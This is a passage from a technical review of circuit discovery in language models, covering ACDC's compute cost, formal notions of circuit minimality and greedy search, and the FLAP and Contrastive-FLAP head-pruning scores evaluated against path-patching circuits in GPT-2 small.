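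2. Start at the output and take its incoming edges one at a time. Replace what the edge carries with its corrupted value and measure how much the model's output changes.
3. If the change is below $\tau$, delete the edge permanently, so that it carries the corrupted value from then on. Otherwise keep it.
4. Move back to the next component that still has an edge leading forward, and test its incoming edges in the same way. Stop at the input.

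According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the usual measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Let $p_E$ be the full model's distribution over next tokens and $p_C$ the distribution when only the edges in $C$ carry clean values. ACDC deletes edge $e$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_E \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_E \,\|\, p_C) < \tau$$

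A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit but lets its output drift further from the full model's, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes.

Each deletion changes the network the next test runs on, so ACDC has to test the edges in sequence, which Barez and colleagues list as a reason it takes so much compute. It also cannot reuse scores from one threshold at another, because a different decision early on alters all the later tests. A sweep over ten values of $\tau$ therefore takes ten complete runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that the order in which ACDC tests the edges into a component (reverse, random or index) significantly affects the result, so a careful researcher would vary the order as well.

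The number of tests depends on the number of edges. Wu and Barez give 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. Of these, 28,512 connect one head to another, which is three times the 9,504 pairs because each head has separate query, key and value inputs. The rest involve the MLPs, the token embeddings and the logits. Counting the same way in any model gives

$$|E| = (3H+1)\left(L + (H+1)\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\right) + LH + L(H+1) + 1$$

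This formula reproduces Wu and Barez's counts for GPT-2 small and three other models. The largest count is 2,235,025 edges for GPT-2 XL. Llama-3-8B-Instruct has about five times as many parameters but only 1,592,881 edges, because it has fewer layers and fewer heads in total. The formula gives 810,703 edges for GPT-2 large.

These totals are upper limits on the number of tests, because ACDC can skip the inputs of any component that has lost all its outgoing edges. Sources differ on how many forward passes each test takes. Barez and colleagues count one, as do Atkinson and Prakash (2024) in their lecture notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, while Wu and Barez count two. One should be enough, since the comparison value is already known from an earlier test. The difference is a factor of two, which doesn't affect how the total number of passes scales.

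In Wu and Barez's measurements, ACDC took about 18,000 seconds, or five hours, on an A100 to find a circuit for one IOI prompt in GPT-2 large. Gradient-based methods, which estimate the effects of all edges at once, took less than ten seconds. If ACDC tested every edge, it spent about 22 milliseconds on each. At that rate, it would need nearly ten hours for one prompt in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, even if a pass through that much larger model took no longer.

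The evidence on how well this computation recovers circuits is mixed. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and Conmy and colleagues report that earlier manual work had already found all 68. ACDC did less well on other tasks. Atkinson and Prakash cite an average score of 0.596 for separating the edges of known circuits from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep, scored 0.692.

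However, subnetwork probing, unlike ACDC, also seemed to find working circuits in networks with scrambled weights, where no real circuit should exist. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives another reason to spend the extra compute on ACDC. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from a gradient-based method recovered 2–15%.

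### How cost limits research

Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that the computation required for path patching in models like Qwen2.5-7B limited their search for good thresholds, and that their settings were not optimal for GPT-2 large. Some of the circuits they use as ground truth may therefore be poor, and a faster method that found a better circuit could score badly against them. Andersen and colleagues know of no earlier path patching study of any of their models except GPT-2 small, so the circuits for the other models can't be checked against published ones. Their tables give a single result for each setting, so readers can't tell how much a circuit would change with another 100 prompts.

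Running time also affects which questions researchers can ask. Wu and Barez wanted a separate circuit for each prompt, but ruled out ACDC because it was too slow. At five hours per prompt, running ACDC in GPT-2 large on all 1,000 prompts in their IOI dataset would take about 208 days on one A100. Averaging over prompts avoids a separate search for each one, but it can hide differences such as the one between the two name orders in IOI.

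Time and memory also constrained a study of more complicated language, *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025), which looked for the circuits that GPT-2 medium uses to follow relations between clauses. For example, "Bob is hungry, so" should lead to a different ending from "Bob is hungry, but". Miao and Kan considered activation patching too slow and used a gradient approximation that they found was about 1,000 times faster. This let them study 13 relations and repeat each experiment five times on different samples. Even so, they used only 32 examples per search and chose GPT-2 medium because its memory needs were manageable, although they also tried GPT-2 large.

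Finding and understanding a circuit takes researchers' time as well as computing time. Conmy and colleagues automate the search for a circuit but leave it to researchers to work out what each component does. Wu and Barez note that people already find circuits of hundreds or thousands of edges hard to inspect. A search that returns 221 heads in Qwen2.5-7B therefore leaves a lot of manual work, however quickly it runs.

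## What it means for a circuit to be minimal

A circuit is minimal if it contains no component it could do without. When a search returns 221 heads, the model may need all of them for the task, or many may have passed a threshold by chance. Researchers have defined minimality in several ways, and a circuit that is minimal under one definition can be twice as large as necessary under another.

### Three criteria for a circuit

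Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by faithfulness, completeness and minimality. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ a circuit, and $F(C)$ the average logit difference when every head outside $C$ has its output fixed at its average over corrupted prompts. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the heads in the set $K$.

A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

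$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

For the 26-head IOI circuit the gap is 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers disable the same heads in the circuit and in the model and compare the results. For every subset $K \subseteq C$, the following should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit fails and the model carries on, something outside the circuit can do the same job.

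A circuit is minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense if every head $v$ in it matters under some condition. For each $v$ there must be a set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ that makes this difference large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Testing faithfulness takes one measurement, but testing completeness fully would take one for each of the 67 million subsets of a 26-head circuit, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. When they disabled random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit's logit difference stayed close to the model's. They then chose the set of heads to disable, $K$, greedily, adding one head at a time, and found sets for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. Because the sets mix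 classes in this way, they give little indication of what the circuit is missing.

Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit with 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative name movers and a few others. It was more faithful than the full circuit, with a gap from the model of 0.1 compared with 0.46. They still preferred the full circuit because the smaller one did much worse than the model when they disabled random sets or whole classes of heads in both it and the model.

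### Backup heads and single removals

The simplest test of minimality is to remove each head in turn and see whether performance falls. This test fails when a circuit has backup heads. If either of two heads is enough, removing one alone has no effect, so both seem unnecessary, yet removing both destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' criterion lets the researcher first remove one of the two heads, as the set $K$, and then remove the head being tested. The second removal has a large effect whichever head is tested, so both pass.

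GPT-2 small has eight backup heads that keep it working when its name movers are removed. Before the removal, only four of them behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the remaining two favour the repeated name. The negative name movers also contribute to the recovery, because they suppress the correct name less once the name movers are gone, and head 10.7 even begins to promote it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

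These are some of their minimality results, with each score as a percentage of the model's 3.56:

| Head | Class | Heads removed first | Logit difference before removing the head | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | 0.10, 3.0 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 | 1.01 | 0.24 | 22% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 5.8 | Induction | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 | 3.83 | 7% |
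| 9.6 | Name mover | 9.9, 10.0 | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All name movers and negative name movers | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

Every head in the circuit scored at least 1%, which Wang and colleagues count as a nontrivial effect. The test is lenient, though, because a head needs only one favourable set $K$ to pass, and the researchers chose the sets case by case. The formula also measures the size of the change but not its direction, so head 9.6 passes even though removing it raised the logit difference. The whole circuit scores 2.62 in this table, but a gap of 0.46 from the model implies 3.10. This discrepancy is unexplained, so comparisons within the table are safer than comparisons with other results.

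The criterion excludes heads unrelated to the task but, by design, keeps spare ones. This suits a researcher who wants to describe everything the model uses, but it doesn't identify the smallest set of heads that can do the task. The 13-head circuit is contained in the 26-head one and has a smaller faithfulness gap, so it meets any limit on that gap that the larger circuit meets.

### Four stricter definitions

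*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines minimality by faithfulness alone. It assumes a yes-or-no test of whether a circuit is faithful, such as a limit on how far the circuit's output may differ from the model's. It then sets out four notions of minimality, from weakest to strongest.

Their illustration is a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ is exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components by exclusive or. Identical terms cancel, so the output is $x_2$. A circuit is faithful here if it gives the same output as the full network for every input.

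| Notion | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | The first five components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components | $x_2$ |

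A quasi-minimal circuit can contain any number of unnecessary components, provided that one of its components is essential. A locally minimal circuit can still contain a pair of components that can be removed together, such as the two copies of $x_1$ in the table. A subset-minimal circuit has no unnecessary components, alone or in groups, but the network may contain a different, smaller circuit.

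Hadad and colleagues also give a numerical example of a surplus pair. For inputs between 0 and 1, it amounts to three components that each compute $x$. The network adds A, subtracts B and adds C:

| Components removed | Output | Same as the full network? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $x - x + x = x$ | Yes |
| A | $-x + x = 0$ | No |
| B | $x + x = 2x$ | No |
| C | $x - x = 0$ | No |
| A and B | $x$ | Yes |
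| B and C | $x$ | Yes |
| A and C | $-x$ | No |

Removing any single component changes the output, so the full network is locally minimal. But A and B cancel each other out, so removing both leaves the output unchanged. A name mover and a negative name mover could cancel in the same way. Testing heads one at a time can therefore make backup heads look unnecessary and cancelling heads look essential.

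### What greedy searches guarantee

A one-pass greedy search starts with the whole network, goes through the components in a fixed order, and deletes each one whose removal leaves the circuit faithful. ACDC prunes edges in a similar way. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a pass always reaches a quasi-minimal circuit at some point, but it may then delete more components and return a circuit that is not even quasi-minimal.

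The three-component example shows how this can happen if a circuit counts as faithful whenever its output is at least 75% of the full network's. Suppose the search tests A, then C, then B. Removing either A or C leaves an output of 0, so the search keeps both. Removing B leaves $2x$, which meets the threshold, so the search removes B. The first pass ends with A and C, although either could now be removed because the other would still give $x$. A second pass would remove A and keep only C.

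Repeating the passes until one of them removes nothing always gives a locally minimal circuit, since the last pass has checked every remaining component. The price is more tests. A third option uses binary search. It puts the components in order and repeatedly halves the range in which removing one more breaks the circuit. This is very fast, but it guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit. For GPT-2 small, the most tests each method could need are:

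| Search | Guarantee | 144 heads | 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | 8 | 15 |
| One greedy pass | Reaches a quasi-minimal circuit on the way | 144 | 32,491 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | 10,440 | 528 million |

The worst case for repeated passes occurs when each pass removes only one component, which would be unusual.

One pass is enough to guarantee subset-minimality if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. To see why, suppose the search returned a circuit with a smaller faithful circuit inside it, and take a component that only the larger one contains. When the search tested that component, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. Removing the component would therefore have left a faithful circuit, so the search would have deleted it.

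Restored performance doesn't have this property, because adding a head that works against the right answer can push a circuit below the floor. Hadad and colleagues obtain the property with a much stricter test. A circuit must match the model for every input in a continuous range and for every value that the removed components could take over a range at least as wide. The property also depends on a technical condition on how those values combine. They checked such requirements with formal verification software on small image classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, verifying only the input requirement took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for testing sampled inputs. They acknowledge that verification cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, so the guarantee isn't available for circuits in large language models.

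### The smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced quasi-minimality because the stronger goals were so difficult. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. One problem they studied, finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the network on one input, is NP-hard. This means no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

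The problem is still hard when restricted to shallow networks. Some of the other problems studied are harder, and would remain so even with an instant solver for NP problems. Many are also hard to approximate, meaning that, under similar assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

These results are for the worst case, and for perceptrons rather than attention heads. Finding a minimal circuit in a particular model may be much easier. Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is still informative, because existing search methods often return inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. Those failures are some evidence that the problem is hard, but poor heuristics could also produce them on an easy problem.

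For very small circuits, a researcher could test every smaller set of heads. Andersen and colleagues' gendered pronouns circuit has five heads, and GPT-2 small has about 17.7 million sets of four heads or fewer. At 5 milliseconds per test, roughly the idealised speed behind the earlier estimates, testing them all would take about a day. For the 21-head IOI circuit, the number of smaller sets exceeds 10²⁴.

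Hadad and colleagues propose a less direct way to find the smallest circuit when the test is monotonic. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. Suppose a network needs C and also needs either A or B. The blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}, and the smallest circuit must include at least one member of each, which gives {A, C} or {B, C}. Choosing the fewest components that include a member of every blocking set is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it in practice.

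If the search finds only some of the blocking sets, the answer is a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues looked for blocking sets of up to three components in their image classifiers. Some of the circuits from a single greedy pass matched the resulting limit, so they were as small as possible. Redundancy would make this harder in a language model. In GPT-2 small, even the three name movers wouldn't form a blocking set under most thresholds, because disabling all of them reduces performance so little.

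### How greedy search gets stuck

The order of deletions affects which circuit a greedy search finds. If the search deletes one of two interchangeable heads, it must keep the other and everything that head depends on. Deleting the other head instead might have led to a much smaller circuit, but the search never reverses a deletion.

van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, measured the effect in a transformer for symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of numerical data. They looked for the components that make the model write a particular operator, such as sin or log. Their greedy method, iterative patching, sweeps backwards and forwards through the layers until it can remove nothing more. They compared it with PATCHES, an evolutionary search that they designed. PATCHES generates 40 candidate circuits at a time, favours small ones that perform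 well enough, and repeats this for 250 generations. It can bring back a component that earlier candidates left out.

The greedy circuit was larger than the PATCHES circuit in 22 of the 24 settings tested with both methods. The two were the same size in one setting, and the greedy circuit was one component smaller in the other. On average, the greedy circuits had 83 components and the PATCHES circuits had 66. The largest gap was for one of the log circuits, where the greedy circuit had 87 components and the PATCHES circuit had 50. That greedy circuit also failed the faithfulness test on new formulas.

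PATCHES needs far more computation, since it evaluates 10,000 candidates per search in an encoder with roughly 120 components. Its circuits may not be the smallest either. van Breda and Acar call them minimal after testing components one at a time, which establishes only local minimality. The comparison shows that most of the greedy circuits weren't cardinally minimal, but they could still be subset-minimal, because it doesn't establish whether the smaller circuits lie inside them. The model is also specialised, and even the PATCHES circuits take up 40–78% of its components, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models.

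### Size and performance

A circuit's size is meaningful only if the circuit must also reach some level of performance. Otherwise, the smallest circuit is always the empty one. van Breda and Acar set performance thresholds but still got empty circuits for addition and multiplication when they replaced activations with their averages. These operators are so common in the training data that the model tends to write them even when every component is patched. A performance threshold is therefore useful only if the model falls well below it with all components patched.

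A weaker test of performance also tends to give smaller circuits. In Hadad and colleagues' experiments on four image datasets, circuits that only had to match the model on sampled inputs were slightly smaller on average than those that had to match it over a whole range of inputs. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 16 components instead of 19. But fewer than half of the smaller circuits matched the model over the full range, and on one dataset fewer than a tenth did.

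Leaving out heads that oppose the right answer can push restored performance above 100%. When Wang and colleagues removed the two negative name movers from their IOI circuit, its logit difference rose to 4.07, or 114% of the full model's 3.56. The smaller circuit does the task better than the model but describes the model's behavior less accurately. Their faithfulness measure counts the extra 0.51 as an error, whereas a minimum threshold for restored performance doesn't penalize overshooting.

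A circuit also outperformed the full model in symbolic regression, where one log circuit ranked the correct operator first 66% of the time, compared with 31% for the full model. Van Breda and Acar count this circuit as correct, although their written definition of faithfulness allows a difference of only 10 percentage points in either direction. They suggest that circuits do better because the rest of the model no longer interferes with them. Another possibility is that the circuit outputs "log" too readily, which would have improved its score because every formula in its test set contained a log.

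Andersen and colleagues choose the smallest circuit in their threshold sweep that restores at least 75%. This compares 16 candidates but doesn't test whether any heads could be removed from the chosen circuit. For IOI and induction, their manual circuits are smaller than the automatic ones and also restore at least 75%, so neither automatic circuit is cardinally minimal. It is unknown whether the automatic circuits are locally minimal or subset-minimal.

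Checking whether the automatic IOI circuit is minimal would take little compute. Removing each of its 21 heads in turn takes 21 runs of the model, and removing each pair takes another 210, compared with thousands for the search itself. Even testing all 2.1 million subsets of the heads would take only about three hours at the idealised speed.

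## Scoring attention heads for pruning with contrasting prompts

People who compress neural networks also look for small subnetworks that still work, but they rarely test components one at a time. They prune the network by scoring every component, deleting the lowest-scoring ones, and measuring how well the rest performs. Pruning can be unstructured, which deletes individual weights, or structured, which deletes whole components such as attention heads. Structured pruning of heads produces a list of heads, as automatic path patching does, so researchers can compare the two lists directly.

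Andersen and colleagues made this comparison with an existing method, FLAP (Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning), and with their own variant, Contrastive-FLAP, which also uses the corrupted prompts.

### What a pruning score costs

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) introduced an early score for heads. They multiplied each head's output by the gradient of the model's loss, which measures how quickly the model's error changes as that output changes. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score all the heads. Using this score, they removed up to 40% of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, without a noticeable drop in performance on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Performance fell sharply when they removed more, even though removing most heads individually did no harm.

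FLAP takes even less compute because it needs no backward pass. Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, put its compute at about one forward pass, which scores every head in the model however many there are. Andersen and colleagues scored heads on 200 prompts per task, and Contrastive-FLAP also needs the corrupted version of each prompt, so scoring takes four passes over sets of 100 prompts. A path patching search that accepted Wang and colleagues' 26 IOI heads would take 4,682 passes over sets of that size.

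To decide how many heads to keep, the researcher still has to run the pruned model at several levels of sparsity (the share of heads left out). Trying every level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 adds about 200 passes. The total is still less than 5% of the path patching search, and the number of passes doesn't grow with the number of heads.

### What FLAP measures

FLAP scores the input channels of a weight matrix, where a channel is one number in the vector that the matrix multiplies. For attention, it uses the layer's output projection, which turns the heads' outputs into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, each head supplies 64 of the projection's 768 input channels, and FLAP combines their scores into one score for the head.

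Let $x_{nj}$ be the value of channel $j$ on sample $n$, $\bar{x}_j$ its average over $N$ samples, and $w_j$ the column of weights that multiplies it. In the form that Liu and Liu give, the score is

$$S_j = \|w_j\|^2 \cdot \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n=1}^{N} (x_{nj} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

FLAP scores each channel by multiplying the channel's variance by the squared length of its weight column. It then standardises the scores so that it can compare heads in different layers, and it may remove many heads from one layer and few from another.

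The reason for using variance lies in what FLAP does after pruning. Channel $j$ contributes $w_j x_{nj}$ to the layer's output. When FLAP deletes the channel, it adds a constant to the layer to replace the channel's average contribution, $w_j \bar{x}_j$. The squared error that remains on sample $n$ is

$$\|w_j x_{nj} - w_j \bar{x}_j\|^2 = \|w_j\|^2 (x_{nj} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

The score is the average of this over the samples, but with a divisor of $N-1$ instead of $N$. A low score therefore means that a constant can replace the channel.

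Andersen and colleagues instead describe FLAP as giving high scores to heads with larger weights or larger activations. But a channel that equals 10 on every prompt has a FLAP score of zero, while one that alternates between −1 and 1 has a positive score. They also omit the added constant, since they only want to know which heads FLAP would keep.

Such scores may not identify the useful heads well, even for ordinary compression. Liu and Liu used FLAP to remove a quarter of the heads in LLaMA3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The model's accuracy fell from 71% to 56% on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, and from 50% to less than 1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scoring heads by the size of their weights, without using activations, did slightly better on average across five tests.

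Liu and Liu argue that a head's position is a better guide to pruning, and that the highest layers need attention least. Removing attention from those layers preserved 36% accuracy on GSM8K. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because their method keeps part of each head's weights and removes fewer parameters. Their rule would also be a poor way to look for circuits, because in GPT-2 small the top quarter of the layers contains half of the 26 IOI heads, including all three name movers.

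### Why FLAP can discard induction heads

Induction heads in the IOI circuit signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Every clean IOI prompt repeats a name, so this signal varies little and adds little to a score based on variance across clean prompts.

Wang and colleagues disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages over corrupted prompts, because an average over normal IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. FLAP's constant comes from clean prompts, so it would preserve that signal. This is fine for compression, where the aim is to keep the model working. Andersen and colleagues, however, test a circuit by setting the excluded heads to their corrupted activations, which no longer contain the signal. FLAP therefore estimates the damage from a different replacement than the one used in the test.

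Suppose a channel of an induction head equals 2 at the second name and 0 at the other 20 positions of every 21-token prompt. Its variance is zero if FLAP computes it separately at each position, and about 0.18 if FLAP pools all positions. A channel in an unrelated head that alternates between −1 and 1 throughout the text has a variance of 1, so with equal weights FLAP would delete the induction head first. Real induction heads score higher than this because their outputs also carry details that vary between prompts, such as where the name first occurred.

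### Two versions of Contrastive-FLAP

Andersen and colleagues change the score so that it depends on the difference between the two prompts. Their main text defines it for each weight $W_{ij}$ as

$$\tilde{S} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \|X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}}\|_2$$

Here $X_{\text{clean}}$ and $X_{\text{corr}}$ are the activations on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of a vector. In the example above, the induction channel changes from 2 to 0 when the name no longer repeats, so it gets a positive score. The alternating channel scores zero if its activations are the same on both prompts.

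The Contrastive-FLAP formula is closer to that of another pruning method, Wanda, than to FLAP's. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the length of the vector of activations it receives. Contrastive-FLAP replaces those activations with their difference between prompts and, unlike FLAP, does not use variance.

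The derivation for FLAP works for the other two scores as well. Squaring them and adding up over the weights in a column gives the squared error from replacing that channel with some other value:

| Score | Activation term | Replacement that would cause this error |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | Length of the activation vector | Zero |
| FLAP | Variance on clean prompts | Average on clean prompts |
| Contrastive-FLAP (main text) | Length of the difference between clean and corrupted activations | Value on the corrupted prompt |

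Contrastive-FLAP uses the same replacement that Andersen and colleagues use when they measure restored performance. This match justifies the score better than its link to FLAP does, although the error the score measures is only the change in one layer's output.

The algorithm in their appendix instead computes an importance score for each head on the clean prompts and another on the corrupted prompts, then takes the absolute difference between the two. This can give a different result from scoring the difference in activations. If a channel has the values 3 and 4 on two clean prompts, and 4 and 3 on the corrupted versions, both vectors have length 5, so subtracting the lengths gives zero. But the difference between the vectors is (−1, 1), which has length 1.41.

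For Wanda-style scores, the appendix version can never exceed the one in the main text, because the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\, \|X_{\text{clean}}\| - \|X_{\text{corr}}\| \,\big| \le \|X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corr}}\|$$

The appendix calls the scores that it subtracts FLAP scores. If that means variances, the results differ again. These examples have two prompts and a weight of 1:

| Clean activations | Corrupted activations | Length of the difference | Difference of the lengths | Difference of the variances |
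|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0 |
| (0, 4) | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 1.17 | 8 |

The middle row represents a constant signal that disappears when the prompt is corrupted, such as the induction heads' signal that a name has repeated. Subtracting variances would miss this kind of signal, which Contrastive-FLAP is meant to catch. The paper doesn't specify which version produced its results, so it is unclear which of these properties the tested method had.

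### Only half of an indirect effect

Andersen and colleagues write that Contrastive-FLAP uses techniques from causal mediation analysis. It borrows the paired prompts, and the change in a head's activation between them is a causal effect of editing the text. However, the method doesn't intervene on any head. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as an estimate of each component's indirect effect, and the pruning score includes no such estimate.

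Contrastive-FLAP measures how much the input changes the head, but not how much the head changes the output, and an indirect effect depends on both. The weights in its formula come from the head's own output projection, so they determine what the head writes to the residual stream but not what later layers do with it.

Let $\Delta$ be the change in the vector that a head writes, and $g$ the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that vector. For small changes, the effect of patching the head is approximately

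$$g \cdot \Delta = \|g\| \, \|\Delta\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Contrastive-FLAP approximates $\|\Delta\|$, the size of the change. It has no information about $\|g\|$, which reflects how sensitive the output is to the head, or about $\cos\theta$, which reflects whether the change is in a direction that matters for the task. It also loses the sign, so a name mover and a negative name mover can get the same score.

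Michel and colleagues' older score does include a gradient. Atkinson and Prakash explain that Conmy and colleagues adapted it to corrupted prompts, to estimate the effect of replacing a head's output with its corrupted value. Attribution patching, which estimates both factors for every connection, adds only a backward pass to the clean and corrupted runs that Contrastive-FLAP already needs. Even with a gradient, the adapted head score also seemed to find circuits in networks with scrambled weights. Andersen and colleagues don't compare Contrastive-FLAP with the adapted score, though it was an obvious comparison to make.

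### Heads that the score gets wrong

Ignoring a head's influence on the output causes the method to keep some heads the task doesn't need and remove some it does. A head's output can change a great deal between the prompts without affecting the answer. When all three names in an IOI sentence change, any head that copies information about names will change its output, even if it has nothing to do with choosing between "Mary" and "John". Andersen and colleagues found that Contrastive-FLAP did keep heads with no identifiable role in the IOI task.

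A head whose activation changes only slightly can also matter. If the activation changes by 0.2 and each unit of change shifts the logit difference by 6, patching the head shifts the logit difference by 1.2. Patching a head whose activation changes by 2, with a shift of 0.6 per unit, has the same effect, but that head gets ten times the score if the two heads have equal weights.

To explain why Contrastive-FLAP loses some heads, Andersen and colleagues distinguish between two properties. A context-sensitive head has an activation pattern that changes when the corrupted prompt removes the task-relevant information. A task-critical head is necessary for the task. Induction heads have both properties, because they attend strongly to a token only when an earlier sequence repeats. Previous token heads can be task-critical but are not context-sensitive, because they attend to the preceding token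 regardless of the text. Andersen and colleagues argue that such heads will have negligible contrastive scores.

This distinction concerns where a head attends, while the score in the main text depends on what the head outputs. A previous token head attends to the same position in both prompts, but the token at that position may differ. If the first "John" becomes "Alex", the head copies information about "Alex" onto the next word, so its output changes and its score is above zero. The appendix version is more likely to prune the head. Over many prompts with random names, the head's output probably has about the same average size and variance on both sets, so its two scores nearly cancel. Andersen and colleagues report that Contrastive-FLAP found every type of head in the IOI circuit, which suggests that it kept at least some previous token heads in that task.

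Path patching cannot find a head whose output is identical on both prompts, because patching it changes nothing. Leaving such a head out of a circuit also doesn't reduce the circuit's restored performance, because the head gets the same activation either way. These heads therefore cannot explain why Contrastive-FLAP misses part of the path patching circuits, except where noise let one into a circuit. More likely, the method misses heads whose outputs change slightly but with large effects and, if the researchers used the appendix version, heads whose outputs change in ways that leave their overall scores about the same.

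Ordinary FLAP has a different weakness, so it can keep some heads that the contrastive version loses. For example, a previous token head that copies a different name on every clean prompt has a high variance, so ordinary FLAP can keep it. This is why Andersen and colleagues later merge the two lists.

### Results in GPT-2 small

To compare pruning with path patching, Andersen and colleagues looked for the smallest pruned circuit that matched the performance of the path patching circuit on each task. These are the averages over the five tasks, with the last column calculated from the sparsity:

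| Method | Reference heads kept | Sparsity | Heads kept | Reference heads that a random choice would keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAP | 86.61% | 0.45 | About 79 | 55% |
| Contrastive-FLAP | 86.17% | 0.68 | About 46 | 32% |

Both methods keep nearly the same share of the reference heads, but Contrastive-FLAP does so with about 40% fewer heads in total. FLAP's recall is about 1.6 times what random selection would give, and Contrastive-FLAP's is 2.7 times.

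The largest difference Andersen and colleagues describe is on the gendered pronoun task. FLAP needed 87 heads to restore 72.98% of the logit difference, while Contrastive-FLAP restored 74.78% with 38 heads, including all five in the reference circuit. On the docstring task, Contrastive-FLAP's circuit performed better than the reference circuit even though it had lower recall than FLAP's circuit or missed more of the reference heads than on other tasks.

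 Recall therefore doesn't settle how good a circuit is, because a different set of heads may do the task as well or better.

These averages appear only in the paper's text. The table it cites for them lists circuits chosen by a different rule, so readers can't check the averages task by task.

Andersen and colleagues also measured how long each method holds on to the reference heads as it removes more and more of the model. They borrowed the idea of a half-life from radioactive decay. Here it is the sparsity at which half of the reference heads are gone, so a higher value is better. Removing heads at random would give about 0.5. The highest possible value is below 1, and the last column gives it for each task, calculated from the size of the reference circuit:

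| Task | FLAP | Contrastive-FLAP | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.92 (12 heads left) | 0.90 (14) | 0.93 |
| Greater-than | 0.88 (17) | 0.92 (12) | 0.97 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.70 (43) | 0.81 (27) | 0.98 |
| Induction | 0.81 (27) | 0.87 (19) | 0.92 |
| Docstring | 0.74 (37) | 0.79 (30) | 0.84 |

Contrastive-FLAP does better than FLAP on four tasks and slightly worse on IOI, where FLAP is already close to the maximum. If FLAP's figure is right, nearly all of the dozen heads it ranks highest on IOI prompts belong to the reference circuit. FLAP may do well on IOI because the names vary from prompt to prompt, which gives the heads that handle them a high variance. But names vary in the induction prompts too, and FLAP does less well there.

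The gendered pronouns figures are the least reliable because the reference circuit has only five heads, so a single head can shift the half-life a lot. FLAP's value of 0.70 also conflicts with another result in the paper, where FLAP still had three of the five heads at a sparsity of 0.76.

When pruning comes before path patching, the sparsity at which pruning removes its first reference head is more informative than the half-life, because the later search cannot recover a removed head. On the induction task, FLAP removed its first reference head at a sparsity of 0.13, after removing about 19 heads, while Contrastive-FLAP didn't remove one until 0.57, after about 82. Andersen and colleagues saw a similar pattern for IOI, so the contrastive score may be safer there despite its lower half-life.

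### Why pruning alone keeps too many heads

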